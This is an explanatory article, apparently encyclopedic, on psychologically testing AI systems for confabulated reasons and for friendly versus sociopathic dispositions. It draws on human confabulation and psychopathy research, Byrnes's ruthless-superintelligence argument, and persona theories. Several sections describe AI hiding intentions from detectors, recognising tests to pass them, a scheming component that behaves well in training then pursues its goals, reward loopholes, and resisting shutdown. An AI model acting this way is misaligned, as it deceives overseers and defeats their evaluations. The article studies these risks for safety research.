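# Psychological testing of AI systems: confabulated reasons, and telling friendly from sociopathic behaviour

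## What psychological testing of an AI system is

Psychological testing of AI systems uses methods from psychology to find out how an AI system tends to behave and whether its accounts of itself are true. The methods include personality questionnaires, clinical interviews, staged temptations and experiments on how a system explains its own choices. Nearly all of this work concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model's behaviour comes from training rather than from instructions written line by line, so even its developers mostly learn what it will do by watching it, much as psychologists learn about people.

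For example, a shop might use a model to handle refunds and instruct it to keep them low. A customer sends in a valid claim for a broken kettle, and the model pays. When a manager asks about the decision, the model replies that the customer was entitled to the money and that refusing her would have been unfair.

The model behaved well and gave a good reason, but that may not be its real reason. It may pay every claim that includes a receipt number, and it may have written the sentence about fairness only because such a sentence fits well after a question like the manager's. We also don't know whether it would pay if the shop kept no log of its decisions and a refusal counted in its favour. A friendly system, as the term is used here, respects other people's interests even when nobody observes it and when harming them would help with its task. A sociopathic system does so only as far as this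 serves its own ends (the word is a label for that pattern, not a diagnosis). In the kettle case, both would pay, and quite possibly both would write the same explanation.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers called parameters. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2023) reports that GPT-3, an early example, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on hundreds of billions of words from the internet and books. During training, the network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the piece that actually came next gets a higher probability. To produce text, the program picks a piece according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process. A setting called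 temperature controls how much chance affects each pick. At zero, the program always picks the most probable piece, so the same input should give the same output every time.

A network at this stage will continue any text in a way that fits it. Developers turn it into an assistant by post-training. They show it examples of good answers, have people or other models compare pairs of answers, and adjust the parameters towards the answers the graders prefer. Because graders prefer courtesy and talk of fairness, these are weak evidence of anything deeper in the assistant.

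A model's persona is the character it presents in conversation. Post-training gives the model a default persona, but a few lines of instruction can replace it, so the same network can play a patient tutor in one conversation and a surly clerk in another. In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) therefore advise treating a questionnaire result as a property of the model under a particular prompt, not of the model in general.

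Many current models also write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can influence the answer because the model processes it as it continues writing. But it may not include everything that influenced the answer, since much of the computation happens inside the network and is never expressed in words.

That inner computation consists of activations, long lists of numbers that the network calculates as it processes each piece of text. At one stage of the network the list may hold several thousand numbers, and researchers can treat it as a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. In this space a direction can stand for a concept. A simple way to find one for, say, lying is to run the network on many texts in which a speaker lies and on matched texts in which the speaker tells the truth, average the activations for each set, and subtract:

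v = (average activations on lies) − (average activations on truths)

For a new text with activations h, researchers multiply each number in h by the matching number in v and add up the products. The sum roughly measures how strongly the concept is present. Researchers can also intervene by replacing h with h + αv, where the number α sets how much of v is added, and checking whether the output changes. An intervention that changes the output in the expected way is better evidence than the sum alone, since v may instead represent something that accompanied the lies in the sample, such as their topic.

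### Dispositions, reliability and validity

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across situations, including ones nobody has observed yet. A glass on a shelf is fragile even though it hasn't broken. Friendliness is also a disposition, so a single friendly act, such as giving a refund, cannot establish it. Testers have to infer how the system would behave in untested situations from how it behaved in the ones they tested.

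Psychologists judge such tests by their reliability and validity. *Is Machine Psychology here?* (Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues, 2024) takes both criteria from the professional standards for testing people and applies them to AI systems. Reliability is how stable the score is when testers repeat the test. Validity is how well the test measures what its users say it measures. A test can be reliable without being valid. For example, if a tester measures kindness by counting how often a person says "please" at dinner, the count may be nearly the same every evening, but it measures manners rather than kindness.

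High reliability scores are easy to get with language models. Löhn and colleagues point out that a tester who sets the temperature to zero gets perfect agreement between repeated runs, but sees only a small fragment of what the model can do. Repeating the same items also doesn't reveal models' well-known sensitivity to wording. To detect that, testers have to rephrase the items or check whether the model answers consistently across several items meant to measure the same thing.

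Evidence for validity is harder to get. It can come from the content of the items, the way they cluster statistically, or agreement with other measures of the same trait. It can also come from how test takers arrive at their answers. Psychologists usually study this by interviewing them, on the assumption that people can say how they arrived at an answer.

### Confabulation in people

People often cannot accurately report the reasons for their choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) makes the classic case against self-explanation, drawing on other laboratories' results and its own small studies. In one study, interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one. No one mentioned position as a reason, and when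 the interviewers asked about it, virtually everyone denied that it had played any part.

In another study 81 students memorised pairs of words, among them "ocean–moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tests the memorised pairs raised the share of students who gave the target word (here the brand Tide) from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs well but almost never gave them as a reason. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

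Nisbett and Wilson also described a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even under persistent questioning. Some people had first seen a decoy, a weight twirling on a cord, which Maier knew didn't help. All of them credited the decoy and denied that the swinging cord had mattered.

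Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own judgements by consulting a general theory of what causes what and reporting whichever cause seems plausible, rather than by looking inward at the process. In another result consistent with this, students who read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* said that a description of a messy crib had made the passage more moving, although it had made no detectable difference. Students who had read a version without the description predicted almost exactly the same effect, which suggests that an outsider could have guessed everything in the readers' reports. On this account, self-explanations are correct when the real cause is conspicuous and plausible, as it often is.

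Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations where they expected people's reports to be wrong. They added that their own guesses about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

The split-brain reports come from patients whose surgeons had cut the bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. In most people the left half produces speech, and each half sees the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient a chicken's claw where only the left half could see it and a snow scene where only the right half could. He then chose matching pictures, a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken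 shed. His left half, which produced this explanation, had never seen the snow. The true cause of a confabulated answer is rarely this clear, but there are few such patients and their brains are far from typical.

Experiments on choice blindness showed something similar in healthy people. The Swedish group behind them, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), wrote in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, yet no experimental programme was carrying it on. In the group's experiments, the experimenter holds up two photographs of faces and the participant picks the more attractive one. The experimenter then uses sleight of hand to pass over the other photograph and asks the participant to explain the choice. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 paper on theories of consciousness,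 reports that many of the switches went unnoticed and that people justified choices they had not made. In a later version, experimenters secretly altered people's answers to a survey on moral questions, and the participants' attitudes shifted lastingly towards the altered answers, so a made-up reason can evidently become part of what a person believes.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical critique, disputes the lesson usually drawn from the stocking study. It argues that the shoppers failed to identify the cause of a mental process, whereas introspection is about the process itself. A shopper may be right that she compared the sheerness of the stockings and preferred the last pair, yet have no idea why the last pair looked better. The objection seems fair, but it doesn't much help someone who wants to know what will sway the next decision, because they need to know the cause.

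A more serious correction comes from the experiments in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). People made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, each with nine attributes such as size and nearby traffic, and then stated how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers worked out the real weights by fitting a model to the choices. The stated and fitted weights agreed closely, with an average correlation per person of 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, though it was 0.57 when people chose between real films. People were less accurate about which shortcuts they had used to combine the attributes. Because people might have inferred their weights from their own behaviour, the researchers also showed the same choices to observers and paid them for correct guesses. The people who had made the choices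 were more accurate than the observers, which points to some real introspection, meaning reports caused by the inner state itself. Together, the two bodies of work suggest that people report fairly well on considerations they deliberately weigh, but badly on influences, such as position, that they never thought of as considerations.

Confabulation is giving a false account of one's own reasons or states without intending to deceive. It differs from lying, in which the speaker has the true reason available and gives another in order to mislead, and from admitted ignorance, as in "I don't know, it just came to me." It also differs from a factual error, which concerns the outside world. Tide may well have been the best-known detergent, in which case the student's statement was true and only failed as an explanation. In writing about AI, "confabulation" often means any invented fact, such as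 a court case that never took place. The narrower meaning is more useful for the refund model, whose remark about the customer's rights may be correct and still have had nothing to do with the payment. Telling a model's confabulations from its lies is even harder, because it requires evidence that the true reason was available to the model when it gave the false one.

### Psychopathy and its assessment

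People have also long wanted to tell real consideration for others from a convincing imitation, and forensic psychologists have built an instrument for this. They use the term psychopathy for a cluster of traits that includes lack of empathy and remorse, shallow emotion, manipulation and impulsiveness. The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley popularised the idea in his 1941 book *The Mask of Sanity*. Psychopathy has no entry of its own in the main American diagnostic manual. Green explains in *Why we may be looking at psychopathy all wrong* that the nearest entry is antisocial personality disorder, which rests mostly on observable behaviour such as rule-breaking and aggression. A person can behave this way without being emotionally cold, and an emotionally cold person may have no criminal record. Nadja Heym, a psychologist at Nottingham Trent University, told BBC Science Focus for *The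 5 most surprising lessons about psychopaths* that some researchers see psychopathy as the extreme end of antisocial personality disorder and others see it as a disorder with features of its own. People now use "sociopathy" loosely for either condition. The manual's first edition, in 1952, had a category of sociopathic disturbance, but no current diagnosis uses the name.

The standard instrument for assessing psychopathy is the Psychopathy Checklist, which the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare published in 1991. An assessor scores 20 items, including glibness, pathological lying, lack of remorse and early behaviour problems, at 0, 1 or 2 points each. The maximum is 40, and the threshold for psychopathy is usually 30 but sometimes 25. The scores are based on an interview and the person's files, which record behaviour that many people witnessed over many years. Assessors use the files because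 the traits being assessed include lying and manipulation. Green notes a paradox in studies that rely on questionnaires instead, which ask possibly deceitful people to report their own deceitfulness. On the checklist, being charming in the interview doesn't help a person whose files contradict that impression, and charm is one of the items scored.

Courts and prisons eagerly adopted the checklist. In The Marshall Project's interview *Have We Been Wrong About ‘Psychopaths’?* (2025), the philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen estimated that assessors have applied some version of it to hundreds of thousands of people. In the United States, it has played a part in decisions on parole and the death penalty. Larsen grants that different researchers often give the same person the same score, but he disputes the checklist's validity. He argues that people with high scores can respond to treatment and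 are not significantly more likely to reoffend, and that the diagnosis should be abandoned.

Larsen's best-known claim is about empathy. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* summarises a 2025 review in which Larsen and three co-authors collected 66 studies of empathy in 5,711 people with checklist scores. Of 1,672 reported effects, 89% were null, meaning the study found no statistically significant link between the score and empathy. The larger and more sensitive studies had, if anything, more null results than the weaker ones. *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?* (Cooperman, 2026) quotes Larsen's bolder wording from an essay, that the performance of diagnosed people in empathy experiments is "entirely indistinguishable from normal controls". Larsen makes a similar case about morality, citing a meta-analysis of 23 studies that found no robust difference in moral judgement.

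"Entirely" goes further than the evidence. A null result means that a study failed to detect a difference, and counting nulls does not measure how large the difference might be. The review found the reporting in its 66 studies too patchy to pool. Campos, Pasion and colleagues pooled a much larger literature of 477 records in *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy*. They found that samples with more psychopathic traits scored 0.40 standard deviations lower on affective empathy (sharing what others feel) and 0.22 lower on cognitive empathy (working out what others feel). Groups that differ by this much still overlap heavily, which is also evidence against the popular picture of people with no empathy at all. In *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men*, Radecki, Maurer and colleagues (2026) compared 178 prisoners who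 scored 30 or more on the psychopathy checklist with 289 who scored 20 or less. The high scorers reported less concern for people in misfortune. This result counts against Larsen, but it comes from a questionnaire and so depends on self-description, which the checklist's designers took care not to rely on.

Green replies to Larsen that the empathy tests are too narrow. Many measure whether someone can recognise an emotion in a face, but a person may do this well and feel no concern, or may have ordinary empathy and switch it off when it gets in the way. *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates’ Cognitive Empathy* fits this reading, since checklist scores there were unrelated to how well prisoners read emotions from photographs of eyes. But if every failure to find a deficit is taken to show only that the test was too narrow, no result could count against the construct. The relevant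 evidence would be how people behave when concern for others requires a sacrifice, and laboratories rarely create such situations.

The two sides disagree less about prediction than they seem to. Green cites recent evidence that the checklist helps predict future offending and prison misconduct, while Larsen and his co-authors describe the link as moderate at best. Henry Richards, a forensic psychologist whom The Marshall Project also interviewed, objects that Larsen offers no other explanation for why a small number of people commit so many crimes. He may be right, but the lack of a better theory does not make a questionable measure valid. For anyone borrowing from this field, the checklist's procedure of comparing what people say about themselves with a long record of what they did is better supported than the idea of a distinct psychopathic type.

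### The beginnings of machine psychology

The first researchers to give language models psychological tests were more interested in how the models think than in their character. Binz and Schulz treated GPT-3, a model from 2020, as a participant in cognitive psychology experiments because psychologists had designed these to show how someone solves a problem, not only whether they succeed. They began with twelve short written problems, most of them famous. GPT-3 answered six correctly, and its six mistakes were ones that people commonly make.

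GPT-3's answers looked very human until Binz and Schulz changed the problems slightly. One puzzle states that 15% of a city's cabs are blue and 85% are green. When they asked how likely it was that a cab in an accident was black, GPT-3 answered 20%. When they reordered the cards in a logic puzzle, its answer changed from right to wrong. The original problems, or something close to them, were probably in GPT-3's training text, so Binz and Schulz generated new ones by computer. In a game of repeated choices between two uncertain payoffs, GPT-3 earned more than human participants but, unlike people, gave no sign of deliberately trying the less familiar option to learn about it. It failed badly at a causal reasoning task. Newer models have long since surpassed GPT-3, but researchers still use the method, especially changing the surface of a problem to see whether the answer changes too.

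A year later Hagendorff and colleagues set out a research programme called "machine psychology", covering reasoning biases, social interaction, language and learning. They preferred behavioural experiments to questionnaires because self-reports may be unreliable in people and change with the prompt in models. In a good experiment, the researcher states beforehand how the model should behave if it has a certain trait or ability and how it should behave if it doesn't, and includes controls to rule out other explanations. They also warned that a model may have an ability even when it fails to show it, just as people who can add still make mistakes. They favoured studying behaviour partly because outsiders can run such experiments on commercial models whose internal workings companies keep private.

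Löhn and colleagues examined 25 studies, published between June 2022 and September 2023, that gave AI models a total of 34 different psychological tests. Seventeen of the studies tested only GPT-3 or its successors. Löhn and colleagues set seven requirements for this kind of research. A test should be reliable and valid, suit the kind of input and output a model can handle, not have appeared in the model's training text, and be valid for every model in a comparison. Any translation should be sound, and researchers should report their settings fully enough for others to repeat the work. They judged that 13 of the studies made no attempt to check reliability and 18 made no attempt to check validity.

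One researcher concluded that GPT-4 could work out what other people believe, but another made trivial changes to the test items and concluded that it could not. Löhn and colleagues thought that stricter procedure alone would not solve such problems, and that researchers would have to define traits anew for language models instead of borrowing them from human psychology.

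## What would distinguish a friendly system from a sociopathic one

There are at least three possible explanations for why the refund model pays for the broken kettle. It may have a stable concern for customers' interests, which would make it friendly. It may pay only because its developers reward such behaviour or because someone may be watching, which would make it sociopathic. Or it may be playing a considerate shop assistant, a character that another context could replace. Neither word fits this third case well, because the character may be entirely considerate for as long as the model plays it.

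These explanations come apart only when testers change the situation.

| Change to the situation | Stable concern | Reward or observation | Replaceable character |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop keeps no log | Pays as before | Refuses once it judges that nobody will find out | Pays while the text still reads like a scene with a considerate assistant |
| Each payment counts against the model | Pays, unless the cost becomes very large | Refuses when the cost exceeds the likely penalty for refusing | Does what such an assistant would do in a story |
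| A kind of claim that never came up in training | Looks for a fair result and errs only through ignorance | Looks for whatever its reward seems to depend on | Behaves as similar characters do in its training text |
| A prompt asks it to play a ruthless claims adjuster | May talk like one but still pays valid claims | Plays the part if that earns reward or goes unpunished | Becomes the adjuster and refuses |

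None of these changes is enough on its own. A model that pays when the shop keeps no log is probably not calculating what it can get away with, but it may still be playing a character. It may also just have a habit, such as paying any claim that includes a receipt number, which looks like concern until a claim arrives that the habit doesn't fit. If the model also pays valid claims while playing the adjuster, its behaviour is less likely to come from a character that another role can replace.

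The changes are also hard to make. An experimenter always reads the transcript, so "unobserved" can only mean that the model sees no sign of an observer, and models sometimes recognise tests. Testers usually try to make good behaviour a sacrifice by telling the model that it will miss a target if it behaves well, but a model indifferent to the target gives up nothing. A model that plays the adjuster may only be following instructions, especially if it has reason to think no real customer is involved.

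### The argument that a superintelligence would be ruthless

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, argues that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would by default be sociopathic in nearly the sense used here. It would lie and steal whenever that helped it and would not care whether anyone lived or died. Byrnes studies a possible future type of AI that would learn somewhat as the brain does, through reinforcement learning. In this kind of training a program tries actions and receives a number called a reward, and an algorithm makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. His argument has five premises:

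1. A superintelligence could run innovative companies for years or invent new branches of science. Random actions would practically never achieve this, so something must explain how the system finds the right ones.
2. Only two explanations work in practice. Either the system wants certain outcomes and searches for actions that bring them about, which he calls consequentialism, or it imitates skilled people.
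3. Imitation cannot take a system far beyond the human data it learned from, so a superintelligence would have to rely on consequentialism.
4. A search for the actions that best achieve an objective will use any means available, which makes it ruthless by default.
5. Nobody yet knows how to build a powerful system of this kind that is not ruthless.

He bases the fourth premise on the experience of people who built reinforcement learners before language models became dominant, and who often saw their programs exploit loopholes in the objective. An aim such as "it's good if the human is happy" turns into maximising the probability that the human is happy, which drugging the human would achieve. "It's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying". Systems following either rule would behave the same way in a test where every lie is caught.

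Byrnes treats present language models separately because he thinks their abilities come almost entirely from predicting human text. In his view, they imitate people, and most people are not ruthless. But he expects ruthless AI eventually, either because language models will remain imitators and another kind of AI will overtake them, or because someone will modify them to draw fully on consequentialism.

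A commenter objected that reinforcement learning already makes up a growing part of how developers train language models. Byrnes replied that the amount of computing used for it matters less than whether it has erased the effects of training on human text. He said he would definitely be confused by a non-psychopathic model trained by reinforcement learning alone, with no human text, and probably by one with so much reinforcement learning that its chain of thought was no longer in any recognisable language. Naming such results in advance is useful, though no developer is likely to run the first experiment just to test his view.

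### Replies to the argument

Commenters dispute several of the essay's premises. Some suggest that a model could reach great ability by reasoning at length, keeping its best work and training on it, or that programmers could build conventional software that calls on language models at many points. Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To match what humanity has done since 30,000 BC, they would have to build new sciences on other new sciences without any help. He thinks that present models could not do this, and that modified ones would have to keep updating their parameters, with some mechanism to decide which new ideas to keep. That mechanism would have to check ideas against results to stop errors from accumulating, but its influence would then gradually replace that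 of the human text, and the models would lose whatever decency they took from that text.

Another commenter thought it more likely than not that developers could preserve a good character by repeating the training that produced it as the model kept learning. People also interpret new experiences through the values they already have, which often strengthens those values. I find this the best of the replies, because having to check ideas against results does not mean training must reward only results. But nobody has built a system that learns in this open-ended way, so neither side has data.

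A third objection was that cheating may earn an AI less reward than following the rules honestly. People who exploit their friends whenever possible tend to get caught, and developers can watch an AI far more closely than people can watch each other. Careful deceit also requires keeping track of both the truth and the lie. Byrnes doubts that this is difficult, since anyone can discuss the plot of a television series and then the actors in it. In his view, lying is emotionally tiring for people only because most of them are not sociopaths. A capable system could work out what its overseers were looking for, and if developers trained it against a detector of bad intentions, it might learn to hide those intentions.

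People are the obvious counterexample, since they pursue goals well enough to have built a civilisation and are mostly not ruthless. Byrnes accepts this and thinks a solution for AI probably exists too. He credits people's decency to social instincts that evolution built into the brain's reward system. AI developers write reward functions themselves, and they don't know how to write one with the same effect. To show that human concern is more than a response to incentives, Byrnes imagines Alice, a retired hospice nurse, alone with her dying daughter in a house cut off by a blizzard. Nobody will ever know whether she comforts her daughter, does the dishes, or tortures her out of curiosity. He predicts that more than 90% of people in Alice's position would give comfort. The commenter he was answering replied that a daughter is a special case and that many people choose not to look after their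 parents. Still, a test of friendliness would ideally reproduce Alice's situation, because nothing she does can bring her a reward or a penalty.

I think the weakest premise is that great ability has only two explanations. Byrnes's main defence of it is that if there were another route to superintelligence, many people would be working on it and he would have heard. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) agrees with him that there is no reason to expect a pure imitator to surpass the people it imitates. But it also describes an intermediate case, in which a model that predicts people predicts what a hypothetical, more capable person would write. Such a model can produce work beyond anyone in its training data, but only work that some conceivable human could do.

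### Imitation and its limits

Byrnes's milder view of present models depends on imitation being fairly safe. Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend that claim in detail in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. A system that seized control and let humanity die out would be a very poor imitation of a person, and training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from a person.

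Most of Cohen and Hutter's paper rebuts six arguments for the opposite conclusion. One of these, adapted from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, is that an imitator might contain something very like a sociopath, a part with its own goals that knows it is in training. This part would imitate people well so that training leaves it alone, then pursue its goals after release. Cohen and Hutter give two reasons to doubt this. First, such a part would exist only because it helped to predict human behaviour, so it would have no need to believe in a world that continues after the next parameter update. Second, the network would also need another part to work out what a person would do. During training the scheming part would only approve that part's output, which adds nothing to the prediction, so training should gradually remove it. They admit that the second reason is not decisive.

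Another of the six arguments is that a model might treat its own conversation as the opening of a story about an AI that takes over the world, and continue the story. Cohen and Hutter reply that human authors can describe such a takeover but don't know how to carry one out, and an imitation of an author wouldn't know either.

Their conclusion concerns extinction, which is a much lower bar than friendliness. People cheat and exploit each other, and a good imitator of people would do so in similar circumstances. Even on extinction the argument has a gap, because no human has held that much power and so no data show what one would do with it. It also applies only to pure imitators. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, describe all leading language models as reinforcement learners tied to a model that only predicts. Roughly, training maximises

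reward − β × (divergence from the predictive model)

where β sets how heavily training penalises answers that the predictive model would rarely give. They argue that this tie may not hold. Present chatbots are therefore a mixture of the two sources of ability that Byrnes keeps apart, and his argument and the imitation argument each cover only part of what they do.

### What "the model's character" refers to

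A network trained on human text has learned to continue the words of many kinds of people, so it isn't obvious whose character a test measures. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, suggest describing a chatbot as a performer who improvises a part. Their example is the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, and then asks what the object was. If the user regenerates this last answer, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, because it never chose one. They argue that, in the same way, the chatbot has not settled on a character at the start of a conversation. Many characters are compatible with the text so far, and each new sentence rules some out.

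Shanahan and colleagues say that a chatbot has no true self, only "role-play all the way down", so a user who provokes threats from a polite chatbot has not revealed what it is really like. On this view, "the model's character" is shorthand for a range of characters and how easily different contexts bring each one out. Bad behaviour can still do harm, since a chatbot that plays a swindler and has access to a bank account can steal real money.

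They also suggest a way to tell different kinds of false statement apart. A model that is making something up gives varying answers when a tester regenerates its reply, while a model playing an honest character with outdated information keeps giving the same wrong answer. A model playing a deceiver may also be consistent, but its lies depend on what the listener knows. Suppose it plays a crooked car dealer with two customers, one who knows only the car's mileage and one who knows only its age. To cheat them both, it must lie about the age to the first and the mileage to the second. A tester who plays both customers can catch it by comparing the conversations. This is one of the few methods that separate lies from confabulation by behaviour alone, though it would miss a deceiver that told every listener the same lie.

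Shanahan and colleagues wrote about models before reinforcement learning and said it was unclear how far their account would hold afterwards. Some evidence suggests that characters remain easy to replace after this training. Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* describes work by Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student in psychology at the University of Southern California. Lulla found it easy to prompt released chatbots into personas high in narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, and they often became darker than the prompt required. Strongly prosocial prompts left them roughly neutral. The chatbots had been told to play these parts, so the result may partly reflect their following instructions.

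In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give post-training a larger role. All three are researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They argue that a network first learns to simulate a huge number of characters, and post-training then selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. The effect of rewarding an answer depends on what sort of character would give it. Anthropic's researchers find that this explains emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow fault makes a model behave badly in general.

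Marks and colleagues draw some of their evidence from clichés. They asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and wrote the start of its reasoning for it, up to a mention of hiding a secret goal. Claude's continuation gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. It is hard to see how post-training could have rewarded this, so the model had apparently filled in the kind of secret that an AI in a story would have.

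It is unclear how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character accounts for. At one extreme, the network has no goals and runs the Assistant much as an operating system runs a program. At the other, it has alien goals of its own and uses the Assistant to hide them. In between, a simple mechanism might switch characters in whatever way training rewarded. Suppose that developers train a model to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to play a well-informed character who lies about them, or it might switch, for that topic only, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. The second character would answer sincerely and pass a test of honesty, but the user would still be deceived. The network might also be producing a story in which the Assistant is a helpful AI that is later corrupted. The Assistant itself would have no such plan, so a tester couldn't discover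 one by examining it.

Experiments by Marks and colleagues outside the usual chat format give mixed evidence about hidden goals. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the formatting that marks a conversation, it continued with the computer code of a notebook file, as a plain predictor might. This counts somewhat against hidden goals. In another experiment, the text said that a coin toss would decide between a dice problem, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to like, and a script for poisoning a city's water, which it tends to avoid. The text ended during the user's turn, just before the result. Claude continued with the result that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. The preference held across 50 versions of the text, whereas the network before post-training typically gave the two results about equal probability. So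 the Assistant's preferences can affect text it is not supposed to be writing. The network may share those preferences, or they may simply affect everything it writes.

If the operating-system picture is right, "the model's character" means the Assistant's character, and a thorough study of the Assistant would be enough to predict behaviour. Otherwise, such a study could describe the Assistant accurately and still miss the danger. This picture also weakens the contrast between concern for others and a replaceable character, because an Assistant that stayed considerate in nearly every context, including ones designed to dislodge it, would in practice have a stable concern for others. Testers could estimate how stable that concern was by varying the context.

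### Empathy and vulnerability

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that concern needs a basis that language models lack. Developers have mostly taught models to predict people's emotions and produce suitable replies. Crable compares this with human sociopaths, who also learn to respond to feelings they don't share. Damasio wants to give machines something of their own to lose. In 2019 he and Kingson Man proposed machines that would track their own health or integrity through internal variables and try to keep those variables in balance. Harmful actions would upset the balance and good ones would restore it. Damasio says an empathic AI must "plan and behave as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

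The review *Artificial consciousness* describes how the roboticist Minoru Asada gave a robot a model of the pain system and a simulated mirror system, so that signs of pain in others would set off a similar state in the robot. The review also mentions a call for a moratorium on research into artificial consciousness until 2050, because a conscious machine might suffer.

Testers could measure more than behaviour in a working machine of this kind. They could check whether the integrity variable fell when someone else came to harm, before the machine acted. They could also disconnect the variable from other people's states. If the machine then stopped helping, its help had depended on that connection and not merely on a learned script.

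A further test would check whether the machine still helps an injured person when it could restore its balance by looking away. A machine that looks away was protecting its own variable, and if Byrnes's fourth premise is right, we should expect a powerful machine to find such a shortcut. Making a machine vulnerable also gives it something to lose, and therefore a reason to resist being switched off. Crable notes that threatening an AI with shutdown could encourage it to evade detection. Research on human psychopathy doesn't give the proposal much support either, because people with strongly psychopathic traits score only modestly lower on tests of empathy.

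### How much a passed test is worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a run of good behaviour should reassure anyone. Suppose that 10% of systems like the one being tested are sociopathic and the rest are friendly. This figure and the pass rates below are invented for illustration. A friendly system passes each test 99% of the time, and a sociopathic one passes with probability s. If the tests are independent, the probability that a system is sociopathic after n passes and no failures is

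0.1 × sⁿ / (0.1 × sⁿ + 0.9 × 0.99ⁿ)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is sociopathic, and that a friendly system would pass a given test 99% of the time. If a sociopathic system would pass 70% of the time, ten passes reduce the probability of sociopathy to about 0.35%. If it would pass 98% of the time, ten passes reduce the probability only to about 9.1%, a hundred reduce it to about 3.9%, and reaching 0.35% takes around 340. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two pass rates, and in the second case each pass multiplies the odds of sociopathy by 0.98/0.99, which is almost 1. Friendly-looking answers to a questionnaire are probably similarly weak evidence, since a sociopathic system could produce them nearly as easily as a friendly one.

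Failures can be much more informative. With the 70% test, a single failure raises the probability that the system is sociopathic from 10% to about 77%, because a sociopathic system is 30 times as likely to fail as a friendly one. With the 98% test, the probability rises only to about 18%. A good test is therefore one that a sociopathic system often fails, and repeating a weak test many times is a poor substitute.

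The formula also assumes that a sociopathic system's chance of failing each test is independent of its results on the others. Real tests often share a format, a tone or an author. Suppose instead that 70% of sociopathic systems recognise the whole set as tests and pass every item, while the other 30% fail the first one. Each item still has a 70% pass rate among sociopathic systems, but only the first pass lowers the probability that a system is sociopathic, from 10% to 7.3%. After ten passes the probability is 7.9%, slightly higher because friendly systems sometimes slip and a system that recognises every test never does. Adding more items of the same design won't help. The tester needs tests that a sociopathic system would have to recognise in some other way, such as a long task in which the chance to do harm comes up only in passing.

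## Questionnaires on a model's own character

Personality questionnaires are easy to give to a language model, and researchers have based many of their claims about the character of particular models on them. A questionnaire can help tell a friendly system from a sociopathic one only if the answers reflect something stable in the model and match what the model does when nobody is asking about its character.

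### How a model fills in a questionnaire

A questionnaire is a list of short statements, called items, such as "I am the life of the party". The tester gives the model an item and asks it to choose a number on a scale, usually from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Most of the questionnaires in this research cover the Big Five, the standard personality traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood). Each trait has several items, and some are reversed, which means that agreeing with them lowers the trait score. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is a regular item and "I keep my cool" is a reversed one. On a 1-to-5 scale, the tester subtracts the answer to each reversed item from 6, then averages all the trait's items to get its score.

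The tester also has to decide how much of the questionnaire the model sees at once. If all the items go into one conversation, each answer builds on the ones before it. *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, describes this problem in early studies. Many later studies start a new conversation for each item.

Chance affects the answers too, so some testers repeat each item. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked every item 30 times and averaged the answers. Other researchers instead read the probability the model assigns to each number on the scale. Contreras could do both for seven models, and the results agreed almost perfectly, so the choice of method seems to matter little.

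### The strongest positive case

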